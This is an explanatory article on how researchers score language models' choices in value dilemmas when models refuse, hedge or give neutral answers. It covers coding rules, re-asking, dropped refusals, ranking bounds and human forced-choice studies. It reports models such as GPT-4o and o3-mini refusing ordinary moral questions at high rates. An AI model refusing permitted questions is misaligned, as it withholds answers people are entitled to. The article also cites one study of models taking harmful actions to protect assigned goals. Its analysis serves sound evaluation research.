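# Refusals and Forced Choices When Language Models Face Value Dilemmas

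## Value dilemmas and the ways a model can decline to choose

A value dilemma is a question in which each available action serves one value but compromises another. Researchers put such questions to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and record which action the model picks. They use many of these picks to work out an order of priority among values, such as truth above loyalty or privacy above care.

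Researchers use dilemmas to study models' values because what a model says about its priorities predicts its choices badly. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank sixteen values by asking, pair by pair, which mattered more, then compared that ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in dilemmas. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but first in their choices.

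Models often do not pick a side in a value dilemma. They may decline to answer, discuss the dilemma without reaching a verdict, judge the options equal, or suggest another option. Researchers have to decide how to treat these answers before they can compute a ranking.

### One kidney, five answers

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models cases in which two patients need a transplant and only one kidney is available. They described each patient by attributes such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and told the models that the transplant almost always succeeds and that the patient who misses out will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. A case built from these attributes might pair Patient A, who is 32 and has no dependent children, with Patient B, who is 55 and has two. Giving the kidney to Patient A would probably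 add more years of life, while giving it to Patient B would keep a parent alive for two children.

Suppose a model is asked whether Patient A or Patient B should get a kidney. A *decisive answer* picks one of the two actions, such as giving the kidney to Patient A because she has more life ahead of her. Any answer that picks neither is a *non-choice*, and there are several kinds. A *refusal* declines to decide, as in "I'm sorry, I can't make that decision", and it is still a refusal if the model adds a reason, such as that the choice belongs to doctors. A *hedge* discusses both sides and commits to neither. For example, the model might weigh Patient A's years against Patient B's children and conclude that the choice depends on one's ethical outlook. A *neutral answer* is a response that researchers write in advance and offer on a list, such as "both patients have an equal claim", "it depends"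 or "no preference". A *third option* is a course of action other than the two in conflict, such as drawing lots.

Some replies are hard to classify as either refusals or hedges. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes a thousand answers by GPT-4o to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model gave a clear yes or no in 510 of them. Under a strict rule that counts any apology or "I can't" as a refusal, the other 490 comprise 436 refusals and 54 replies that engage without committing. Under a looser rule, matched to an earlier study of the same question, only 137 of the same 490 replies are refusals. The difference seems to come from replies that open with an apology and then discuss the dilemma without committing to an answer.

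A model can also engage with a dilemma but refuse the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports 121 answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that were flagged as refusals. In 118 of them, the model engaged with the moral question and declined only to rate it on a numeric scale, most often when the subject was assisted suicide. Anyone who read only the flags would wrongly conclude that the model avoids the topic.

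Refusals also differ in how much they contain. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which studies refusals in general rather than dilemmas specifically, finds that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly refused without elaboration, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro offered some alternative content in 67% of its non-compliant replies. This difference matters a lot for studying values because a bare refusal of the kidney question gives no clue to its grounds. A reason or substitute proposal at least points to a value that might lie behind the refusal, though the stated reason may not be the real cause.

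Even ready-made answers for declining to choose differ in meaning, so a study that groups them as "indecision" combines different kinds of response. Dickerson and colleagues first offered "Flip a coin", and in a follow-up they replaced it with other wordings, including "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Flipping a coin is a procedure for deciding. Saying that both patients deserve the kidney is a judgment about them, and it leaves the kidney unallocated. Asking for more information suggests that the respondent might choose after receiving it.

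### From picks to a ranking

To measure which values a model favours, researchers first tag each action with the values it serves. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) did this for 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike when a friend has worked hard to make it. Eating it serves care for the friend, while declining it serves honesty. When a model picks an action, the values behind it count as selected and the values behind the other action count as neglected. The model's leaning on a value is the selected count minus the neglected count. On truthfulness, GPT-4-turbo leaned 9.4% towards selecting the value, and Mixtral-8x7B leaned 9.7% towards neglecting it.

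Tagging involves judgment, and researchers usually have another language model do it. In the 2025 work on sixteen values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tags, and human annotators checked a sample of 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas. On a scale from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports), they gave an average rating of 4.25 for how well each value supported its action. This supports the tags reasonably well, but whether a choice counts as a "win for truthfulness" always depends on how someone described the action.

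The simplest score is a *win rate*, a value's wins divided by its wins plus losses. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, fixed the opposing pairs in advance. In one of their dilemmas between truth and loyalty, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and she can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. Truth beat loyalty in 93% of the dilemmas where a model made the same choice under four versions of the question, averaged over the models they kept. When there are more than two values, each value's rate covers all its contests. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) compares four principles of medical ethics and finds that justice has the highest win rate for all eleven models, between 57% and 70%.

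Win rates become harder to compare when the contests are uneven, since beating a value that nearly always loses is no great feat. Chiu, Wang and colleagues therefore used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each value carries a rating R, and in the standard formula the expected score of value A against value B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

When two values have equal ratings, E is one half; when one leads by 200 points, its E is about 0.76. After each dilemma, the winner's rating rises in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and the loser's falls by the same amount. An action usually has several values behind it, so one choice can settle several contests. After 3,000 dilemmas, the ratings rank the 16 values. Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models of early 2025, but care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 and tenth and eleventh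 for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the kidney example, Patient A's transplant could be tagged "years of life" and Patient B's "care for dependents". Picking Patient A would then count as a win for years of life. The formula can't score a refusal, because it needs a winner and a loser and a refusal provides neither.

Scoring an answer such as "both have an equal claim" as a draw, with half a point to each side as in chess, implies that the two values weigh the same with the model. Most non-choices do not support that claim. The model may have an *incomplete preference*, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor holds the two equally good. It may have a firm preference that its training stops it from expressing. Or it may put some other value above both, such as equal treatment, so that the winner is a value nobody attached to either action. A draw would be wrong in all of these cases.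 *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) leaves neutral answers out of its rankings, arguing that widespread ties would destroy the order it is meant to measure.

Leaving out responses that decline to choose can also hide differences between models. In a made-up example, two models each face a hundred cases like the one above. The first picks the younger patient sixty times and the parent forty times. The second proposes drawing lots in eighty cases, and in the other twenty it picks the younger patient twelve times and the parent eight times. Both models have a win rate of 60% for years of life, so they rank the same, even though a hospital that consulted them would get quite different advice.

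### The same dilemma in three formats

How often a model declines depends partly on what the question permits, and researchers use three broad formats.

In a *forced choice*, only the two actions count as valid answers. The kidney question would end with "Choose Patient A or Patient B. Reply with your choice and nothing else." *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this type of instruction, requiring exactly "Action 1" or "Action 2". A model can still decline, but the researcher then has to record an invalid response. To make refusal impossible, a researcher can skip the written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researcher can measure the probability of each permitted answer directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does this in a related test with four courses of action, recording the probability of each answer letter at the first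 position of the reply. Every question then yields a preference of some strength, even if the model would have declined to answer in writing.

An *expanded choice* adds neutral answers or third options to the list. The kidney question might now end: "Choose Patient A, Patient B, 'both have an equal claim', 'it depends', or 'draw lots'." Mahajan and colleagues offer four responses to each dilemma, which are the first action, the second, "Equal" and "Depends". They report the share of neutral answers, or neutrality rate, as a separate result. Dickerson and colleagues listed the coin flip as an option between the two patients. Researchers use these terms differently. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) call their allocation question a forced choice, but it also allows "decide randomly", so it is an expanded choice in the sense used here.

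A *free answer* is a reply in the model's own words, with no list of permitted responses. The question is just "Which patient should receive the kidney?", and the reply can be any of the five answers above or a mixture of them. This format is closer to how people use chatbots and gives the model room to explain its reasons, but somebody must read and interpret the replies. For example, if a reply spends two paragraphs on the younger patient's prospects and one sentence on the children, then leaves the decision to the doctors, the reader must judge whether it leans toward either patient. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares value preferences extracted from short answers with those extracted from long-form replies. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier findings that forced value judgments can differ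 substantially from what a model writes when it answers at length.

### What is in dispute

A ranking from forced choices looks much the same whether the model had firm priorities beforehand or none. Researchers therefore need evidence about whether forcing a model to choose reveals priorities it already had or creates them, and whether they can infer anything about those priorities when the model declines to choose. These two questions can be answered independently. For example, someone could hold that forced picks are mostly noise and that refusals are an uninformative habit left over from safety training.

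Most of the argument turns on three positions:

- Forcing reveals what refusals hide: the model has an order of priority that it does not express when it is free to decline, and a question with no way out brings that order into view.
- Forcing produces artifacts: the measured order exists only because the model had to name something, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected of a ranking of human lives by country that appeared when they withheld a neutral answer.
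- The refusal is itself the priority: a model that proposes lots has put equal treatment above the claims of either patient, which is how Hosseini and colleagues read the preference for random allocation in most of their models.

These positions lead to different predictions. If the model has a hidden order of values, its forced picks should stay the same when researchers reword the question or swap the options, and they should match what the model does outside a questionnaire. If the order is an artifact, it should change with wording and position, and the differences between values should shrink once a neutral answer is available. If declining expresses a priority of its own, the model should decline in some dilemmas and not in others, for consistent reasons.

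A single observation rarely settles whether a model's refusals reflect a commitment or conceal something. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that one small model, Gemma 2 9B, abstained on 99.2% of a set of yes-or-no questions when asked directly, but on no more than 3.4% when the researchers gave the cues in puzzle form. This counts against reading the abstentions as a settled commitment, which should hold however the question is presented, and it fits the view that refusals conceal something. But it shows only that the model can produce an answer, and the puzzle format might have shaped that answer as much as a forced-choice format shapes a forced pick.

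## How studies record, drop or forbid refusals, and what each rule does to the ranking

To deal with a model's refusals to choose, researchers may forbid them in the prompt, repeat the question until the model picks a side, leave refusals out of the count, or ignore the written reply and use the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Each rule assumes something about what the model would have chosen, and that assumption can determine which value ranks first.

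### Forbidding refusals and asking again

The simplest way to avoid refusals is to tell the model not to refuse. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this in MoralChoice, a survey of 28 models. It has 687 questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. When asked directly, some commercial models declined a small set of questions, with replies like "I cannot make that decision for you". The researchers therefore began every prompt with instructions to answer in a fixed format, for example only "A" or "B", and not to start with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot".

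Forbidding the models to decline produced answers to most of the questions, but it hid whether they would have declined if allowed. On the question about the dying mother, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models each had a probability of at least 75% of choosing not to assist. All four appear to share a firm preference, but the result can't rule out that some would have declined to answer.

On the questions with an obvious answer, the smaller models often copied "I cannot" from the instruction and continued with random text. Scherrer and colleagues did not count these replies as refusals. On the ambiguous questions, three small models had relatively high refusal rates. Some of those refusals may also be copies, because small models commonly refused with a bare "I cannot".

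Researchers can also repeat the question until they get a usable answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave 85 models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two people or groups. Each model had to write out its reasoning and then answer "A" or "B". If it refused or broke the format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in total. Their impression was that many apparent refusals were formatting failures, but they give no count.

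If that impression is right, there is good reason to ask again, because a misplaced heading isn't evidence about a model's values and discarding the reply would lose a dilemma from the data. But the rule also applies to real refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the final data would contain an answer to more than 99% of the dilemmas. A reader who saw only those data would think the model hardly ever refuses.

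Samway and colleagues report that most models needed fewer than two attempts per dilemma on average. A model that fails on half of its attempts needs two on average, so this figure is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one half. Their charts of how many dilemmas each model had answered after one attempt, two attempts and so on are more informative, and they show that a few models needed many more attempts than the rest.

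The required format can also turn a third option, such as choosing at random, into a decisive answer. In one reply that Samway and colleagues print, the model must choose between two homeless people and two executives. It writes that a coin flip would be morally preferable, but "lacking a true random mechanism" it chooses the homeless people. In another, it writes that the choice between a man and a woman must be random, then picks the man. In a third, it finds no justification for preferring either two criminals or two women and picks the criminals because they came first. A table of decisions would count these replies as votes for homeless people, men and criminals. Samway and colleagues kept the reasoning and labelled it, with "pick randomly" as one of the labels, so readers can still find such cases, which would be impossible if the study had kept only the letter of each answer.

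### Dropping refusals and averaging the rest

Some models in MoralChoice still refused even though refusals were forbidden. Claude 1.3, for instance, sometimes objected that the question was prompting it to give an unethical answer. The researchers reported how often models refused and left those replies out of the scores. Mahajan and colleagues similarly leave neutral answers out of their rankings.

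Scherrer and colleagues asked each ambiguous question in six forms (three phrasings, each with two orders of the options) and collected ten replies to each form. For each form, they calculated the share of valid replies that chose the first action, or entered 0.5 if there were no valid replies. They then averaged the six numbers.

Suppose a model refuses nine times out of ten on one form and picks the first action once. It scores 1 on that form, because its only valid reply was the first action. If it refuses all ten times, it scores 0.5, so a single reply moves the score from complete indecision to complete certainty. Now suppose the model always picks the first action on two of the six forms and always refuses on the other four. Its average is (1 + 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.67, which is below the 0.75 that Scherrer and colleagues require for a "strong preference". Leaving out the four forms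 with no valid replies would raise the average to 1.

A model that always answers but picks at random also scores 0.5, so the main results can't be used to distinguish refusal from uncertainty. This probably had little effect on the survey's general finding that most models were uncertain about the ambiguous questions, since only five of the 28 had refusal rates that stood out, but the scores for those five are less reliable.

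These rates describe the models of 2023, and refusals were already becoming more common. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put self-driving-car dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. GPT-3, the oldest model, refused 12.1% of the time, and they report that newer models refused much more often. The rate also varied by subject, with models giving definite answers about whether to save humans or pets and whether to save more lives or fewer, but avoiding a choice between men and women. If researchers drop the refusals from data like these, the ranking still gives a single percentage for each comparison, but the one for humans and pets is based on nearly all of the questions and the one for men and women on a much smaller and possibly unusual set.

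Some researchers alter the models so that they refuse less. Jin and colleagues did this with four open models, which still refused sometimes, but less often, and gave answers closer to those of humans. The alteration may have revealed preferences the models already had, or it may have produced slightly different models with preferences of their own. The closer match with humans doesn't show which happened, because the original models might have disagreed with humans if they had answered.

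### Reading probabilities and classifying replies

Researchers who don't have the model write a reply usually compare the probabilities it gives to each permitted letter as the first token (a word or part of a word) and record the most probable letter. If a model gives 90% to "I", as in "I'm sorry", 6% to "A" and 3% to "B", this method records A, even though the model would refuse about nine times out of ten if it wrote a reply.

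Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested how often the answer read from a model's first token differs from the answer it writes. They gave six open models 414 questions from American opinion surveys, which covered public issues rather than value dilemmas. The two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, and the smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the questions in writing. But a considerable share had other causes, such as replies that open with "Sure" before giving the answer.

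Small features of the prompt can also shift the first token. In one version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues illustrated the answer format with a sample question followed by "Answer: C". The first token of the largest Llama 2 model then favoured C on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32.1% when the instruction only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options. If C had stood for the same value in every question, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model cared a great deal about that value.

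All six models are now old, and the mismatch shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Anyone who relies on first-token probabilities would still benefit from collecting written replies to a sample of the same dilemmas and counting how often the two disagree.

If researchers do keep the written replies, someone has to sort them. Reading hundreds of thousands by hand is impractical, so many studies use either a program that searches for key phrases or a second language model. Wang and colleagues compared several options against labels that they had assigned by hand:

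| Method of sorting replies | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Searching for matching text | 55% |
| A small language model with no examples | 35% |
| The same model with four examples | 72% |
| The same model after training on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| The same model after training on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The second model that Wang and colleagues used did worse than a simple text search until they gave it examples, so a language model's labels are not automatically reliable. Today's models would presumably do much better without training, but the only way to find out is to label a sample by hand and compare those labels with the model's.

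Sorting replies by their reasons is harder than sorting them by their choices. Samway and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the reasoning in their car dilemmas and had two graduate students check a sample. About 85% of the model's labels were correct, and it found about 86% of the labels the students had assigned. This is accurate enough to describe general patterns, but separating principled refusals from evasive ones this way would involve a fair number of mistakes.

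### One thousand answers under two coding rules

A disagreement about the trolley problem shows how coding rules can change a finding. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked OpenAI's models whether to pull the lever that diverts the trolley. They told the models to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. "Yes" is the utilitarian answer, the one that produces the best total outcome. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian as its logical abilities grow.

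The thousand GPT-4o answers described earlier come from *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a replication of this experiment. GPT-4o clearly answered yes 303 times and no 207 times. Under the original coding rule, 353 of the 490 non-choices count as "other", a category for replies that engage with the dilemma but don't commit. Under the strict rule, only 54 do.

The 299 replies that change category are those that contain an apology followed by a discussion of the dilemma. They typically give the number of deaths in each case, and may end with a statement that the choice depends on one's ethical perspective. Both rules classify the rest the same way. Short replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that" are refusals, while the 54 that remain "other" are mostly requests for more details, even though the prompt names the trolley problem.

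Neither rule changes the number of yes and no answers, and the replication's author says his main findings hold under both. But the choice of rule affects how one explains those findings. He argues that GPT-4o rarely says yes because its safety training makes it refuse. His evidence includes the fact that GPT-4o says yes every time when the prompt describes the trolley scenario in full. The strict rule also fits this explanation well, since it classifies 89% of the 490 non-choices as refusals. The original rule classifies only 28% as refusals, which makes GPT-4o look more like a model that engages with the question but can't decide.

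Leaving out the non-choices has an even larger effect. GPT-4o's yes rate appears to have dropped by eleven points between the two studies, from 41.5% to 30.3%. If we count only the clear answers, it rose slightly, from 57.5% to 59.4%. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how often a user would get a yes, while the second measures which way the model leans when it gives a clear answer.

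The replication also documents some ways automatic coding can go wrong. A program that looks for the word "no" will count "there is no easy answer" as a decision not to pull the lever unless the researcher excludes such phrases. Another model, o3, uses curly apostrophes, which the refusal patterns did not recognise at first. This affected 134 of its replies, and the program could have coded "I can't" as something other than a refusal.

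### What sixty refusals do to a score

To see the effect of each rule, suppose a researcher gives a model 100 dilemmas between value A and value B. The model picks A 30 times, picks B 10 times and refuses 60 times.

If the researcher drops the refusals, A wins 30 of the remaining 40 contests, or 75%. This figure correctly measures how often the model chose A when it made a choice. Using it to estimate the model's priorities over all 100 dilemmas assumes that the 60 refused cases would have split the same way, with 45 for A and 15 for B.

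If the researcher instead gives each value half a point for every refusal, A has 30 + 30 = 60 points out of 100, so it still leads, but by much less. The researcher is then assuming that the refused cases would have split evenly.

The researcher can also assume nothing about the refusals and calculate the lowest and highest possible shares for A. A's share would be 30% if the model preferred B in every case it refused, and 90% if it preferred A in every one. The true share, if there is one, must be between these *bounds*.

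The differences are large on the Elo scale that Chiu and colleagues use for values. Under the Elo formula, a value that wins a share p of its contests against a rival should lead that rival by 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) points.

| What the researcher does with the 60 refusals | Share for A | Elo lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 75% | 191 |
| Gives half a point to each value | 60% | 70 |
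| Gives them all to B | 30% | −147 |
| Gives them all to A | 90% | 382 |

The distance between the bounds always equals the refusal rate, here 60 points. A must win more than half of all dilemmas, counting refused ones in the total, to be certain of leading however the model would have decided the ones it refused. If a model refuses more than half the time, no value can meet this condition.

This standard is demanding, and discarding every ranking that fails it would be excessive. A milder test is to calculate how heavily the refused cases would have to favor B to overturn the result. A and B would tie at 50 each if A won 20 of the refused cases and B won 40, so B would overtake A only if it had won more than two thirds of them. Since B won only a quarter of the answered cases, a researcher might reasonably think this unlikely, but only if the refused dilemmas resemble the answered ones.

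Statisticians have another way to use the refusals, which is to treat them as ties and estimate how common ties are. In 1970, Roger Davidson published a model for contests of this kind. Each value has a strength, s_A or s_B, and a further number ν (the Greek letter nu) controls how often ties occur:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A × s_B))

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A × s_B))

P(tie) = ν√(s_A × s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A × s_B))

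Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so we can set s_B to 1. A won three times as often as B, so s_A is 3. There were six times as many refusals as wins for B, so ν√3 = 6 and ν = 6/√3 ≈ 3.46. Each denominator is then 3 + 1 + 6 = 10, and the model gives 30%, 10% and 60%, as observed.

The model fits exactly because it has two adjustable numbers and the data contain only two independent proportions. It would fit any result in which both values won at least once, so the fit is no evidence that the refusals were ties. With a single pair of values, it also gives the same 3-to-1 ratio as dropping the refusals. The model is more useful with many values, because a single ν must then fit every pair. Two values that often tie end up with similar strengths, even if one wins most of the decided contests between them.

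Counting refusals as ties makes sense only if refusals, like ties, become rarer as a contest becomes more one-sided. With ν at 3.46, the model predicts that two equally strong values will tie 63% of the time, and that a value a hundred times stronger than its rival will tie with it 26% of the time. Researchers can check whether refusals follow this pattern.

Jin and colleagues describe models that answered when the choice was between humans and pets but avoided choosing between men and women. The tie model predicts this if a model clearly prefers humans to pets and has hardly any preference between men and women. Safety training that taught the model to avoid questions about gender, whatever it preferred, would produce the same pattern. A lopsided choice, such as one man against five women, could help tell these explanations apart, because a model that is only undecided between men and women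 should now answer, while one that avoids the topic should still refuse.

### When refusals cluster in the hard cases

The most serious problem arises when a model refuses some kinds of dilemma much more often than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 dilemmas are mild and 50 are severe. The model answers all the mild ones, picking A 40 times and B 10 times. It answers only 5 of the severe ones, picking B each time. If forced to answer the other 45, it would pick B 40 times and A 5 times.

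| | A | B | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dilemmas | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe dilemmas, as answered | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Recorded total | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| The 45 refused dilemmas, if forced | 5 | 40 | – |
| Complete total | 45 | 55 | 0 |

A leads B by 40 to 15 in the recorded answers, but the complete set of choices has B ahead by 55 to 45. The refusals reverse the ranking, even though every recorded answer is accurate.

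Half credit still puts A first, with 40 + 22.5 points, or 62.5%. Davidson's model also puts A first, with 2.7 times the strength of B. Both methods treat a refusal as evidence that A and B are close, but in this example the language model refuses mostly where it would choose B. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been. Only the bounds, which run from 40% to 85% for A, allow for the possibility that B is ahead.

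Reporting the two kinds of dilemma separately would help more. A reader would see that A wins 80% of the mild cases, that B wins all the severe cases the model answers, and that the model refuses 90% of the severe cases. If we assume that the refused cases would have gone the same way as the answered severe ones, B leads by 60 to 40, close to the complete total. But this estimate depends on just five answers, and a value with a 55% chance of winning each contest would win five in a row about 5% of the time.

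Asking again might also correct the ranking, depending on whether the model's refusals vary between attempts. If it has a 90% chance of refusing each severe dilemma on every attempt, ten attempts would produce answers to about 33 of the 50. If those answers all favoured B, as the first five did, B would move ahead by about 43 to 40. But if the model refuses the same 45 dilemmas every time, asking again would add no answers and leave the ranking unchanged.

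Selective refusals also make models hard to compare. Suppose a second model never refuses and makes the same choices the first would make if it always answered. The second model's record would put B first, while the first model's record puts A first. A published comparison would report opposite priorities, even though the models differ only in their willingness to answer.

This reasoning assumes that the 45 forced picks should count. If they are only artifacts of having to answer, the "complete" total is no better than the recorded one. The example shows that dropping refusals and forcing answers can give different rankings, but not which ranking is right.

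Dropping refusals can also change a real model's score substantially. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* tests both the trolley dilemma and the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. OpenAI's o3-mini answered all 1,000 trolley questions and always chose to save the five. On 1,000 footbridge questions, it refused 885 times, said no 81 times and said yes 34 times. If a researcher combined the two dilemmas and dropped the refusals, 1,000 of the 1,115 remaining answers would come from the trolley dilemma, and o3-mini would appear to choose the utilitarian action 93% of the time. As a share of all 2,000 questions, the figure is 52%.

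The few footbridge answers are also a poor guide to the rest. Only 30% of them favour pushing, but when the prompt described the scenario instead of naming it, o3-mini refused none of 100 questions and favoured pushing in 71. The model might not have answered the original prompt the same way had it not refused, since a new wording may change its judgment as well as its willingness to answer. But the bounds for the original wording, 3% to 92%, would at least have shown readers that the 30% was unreliable.

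### What a study should report

Most of these problems are easy to fix because the researchers already have the information and only need to publish it. The replication recommends that researchers analyse non-engagement instead of excluding it, and suggests that they register their methods in advance, although its author admits that he did not register his own. Registration would be particularly useful for coding rules, since researchers who have seen the results can too easily find reasons to prefer one rule.

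A reader who wants to judge a ranking of values needs to know:

- How many times the model picked each action, refused, hedged or broke the format, before any exclusions. These counts should be separate for each model, each pair of values and each level of severity, because a single overall refusal rate can hide the kind of reversal described above.
- The full prompt, including any instruction not to refuse, and whether the researchers altered the model. If they asked again after a failed attempt, they should give the number of attempts and the results of the first attempt on its own.
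- The coding rule, with examples of borderline replies. The 299 replies that apologise and then discuss the trolley problem are the kind of case that a definition alone doesn't settle. If a program or a second model did the coding, the researchers should say how often it agreed with people on a sample of the same replies.
- The ranking under more than one treatment of refusals, together with the bounds. Often the top and bottom values will stay in place while the ones in the middle change order, and readers should know which positions they can trust.
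- When the researchers collected the answers and with what settings, since refusal rates can change even when the name of the model does not.

The researchers should also release the raw replies wherever they can, so that anyone who disagrees with their definition of a refusal can apply another one, as the replication did when it counted the same thousand answers under two definitions.

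## What forcing a choice does to human answers

Psychologists, pollsters and economists had to decide whether to accept "neither" as an answer long before anyone gave language models value dilemmas. In many experiments, they randomly assign people to a group that must choose or a group that may decline. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers shows the effect of forcing a choice.

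### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

Many of the car dilemmas that researchers give to models, including those of Jin and colleagues, derive from the Moral Machine website. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used the site to show visitors accidents that a self-driving car could not avoid. Visitors compared what would happen if the car swerved with what would happen if it stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The outcomes varied in nine respects, such as the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people who would die. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

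Because the outcomes could differ in several ways at once, Awad and colleagues used a statistical method, conjoint analysis, to separate the effect of each factor. Averaged over the other factors, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preference for women over men was much weaker.

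The website had no option for saying that a person's sex or status should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced some of the preferences it recorded. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight general questions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Of these people, 1,129 had to pick one policy. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both kinds of people equally.

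When the first group had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved the women. The second group could choose equal treatment, and 97.9% did. About 80% of the second group also chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was that group's most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

If a researcher dropped the neutral answers from the second group, the comparison of men and women would depend on about 26 people out of 1,223.

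The 87.7% also looks odd beside the weak preference for women on the Moral Machine. The difference is probably because sex was the only thing that distinguished the two groups in Bigman and Gray's question. Someone who thinks sex hardly matters still has no other basis for choosing, whereas on the Moral Machine the number of victims or their ages would usually outweigh a slight preference. A forced-choice percentage shows how many people prefer one option, but not how strongly. A model's win rate for a value has the same limitation, since a value can win 90% of its contests because the model gives it strong priority or because a slight preference happened to settle most of them.

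### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues accepted that how people are asked can affect the result, but objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options had the car "kill" somebody, while the third had it "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". Describing the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would have been just as accurate, and presumably fewer people would have chosen it.

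Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies. A change in participants could explain some of that fall, because the second study recruited from a different online panel and only in the United States.

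The reply also argues that Moral Machine visitors could express indifference without a button for it. A visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide on other grounds, and if millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors. This is a fair point about the Moral Machine, but it only works when the outcomes differ in more than one respect. In a dilemma between just two values, a respondent who wants to ignore both has no other grounds for choosing.

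Awad and colleagues then reported previously unpublished data. After thirteen decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant that age should not count. The results cover 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider.

| Choice | Moral Machine decisions (forced) | Bigman and Gray, equal treatment allowed | Sliders |
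|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | Strongly favour more | Most choose more | Favour more |
| Young or old | Strongly favour young | About 80% equal | Favour young |
| Lawful or unlawful | Strongly favour lawful | Mostly equal at first; 53.1% favour lawful after rewording | Favour lawful |
| Women or men | Weakly favour women | 97.9% equal; 92.6% after rewording | Mostly equal |
| Fit or unfit | Weakly favour fit | 88.8% equal after rewording | Mostly equal |
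| High or low status | Favour high | 84.7% equal after rewording | Mostly equal |

The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both methods show that people usually ask for equal treatment by sex, fitness and status when the format allows it. Awad and colleagues concede a clear gap on status, where visitors favoured high-status characters in their decisions but set the slider to equality. They suggest that the decisions may reveal an implicit bias that the same people would not want a car to act on. Both methods also show that people want to save more lives, so the forced format did not create that preference.

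The main disagreement is about age, and neither method settles it. The pleasant wording probably raised the 80% figure. The sliders have the opposite problem, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced decisions. A visitor who had mostly saved children therefore found the age slider already on the children's side. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among visitors who moved each slider, but people who adjust a starting value often stay too close to it.

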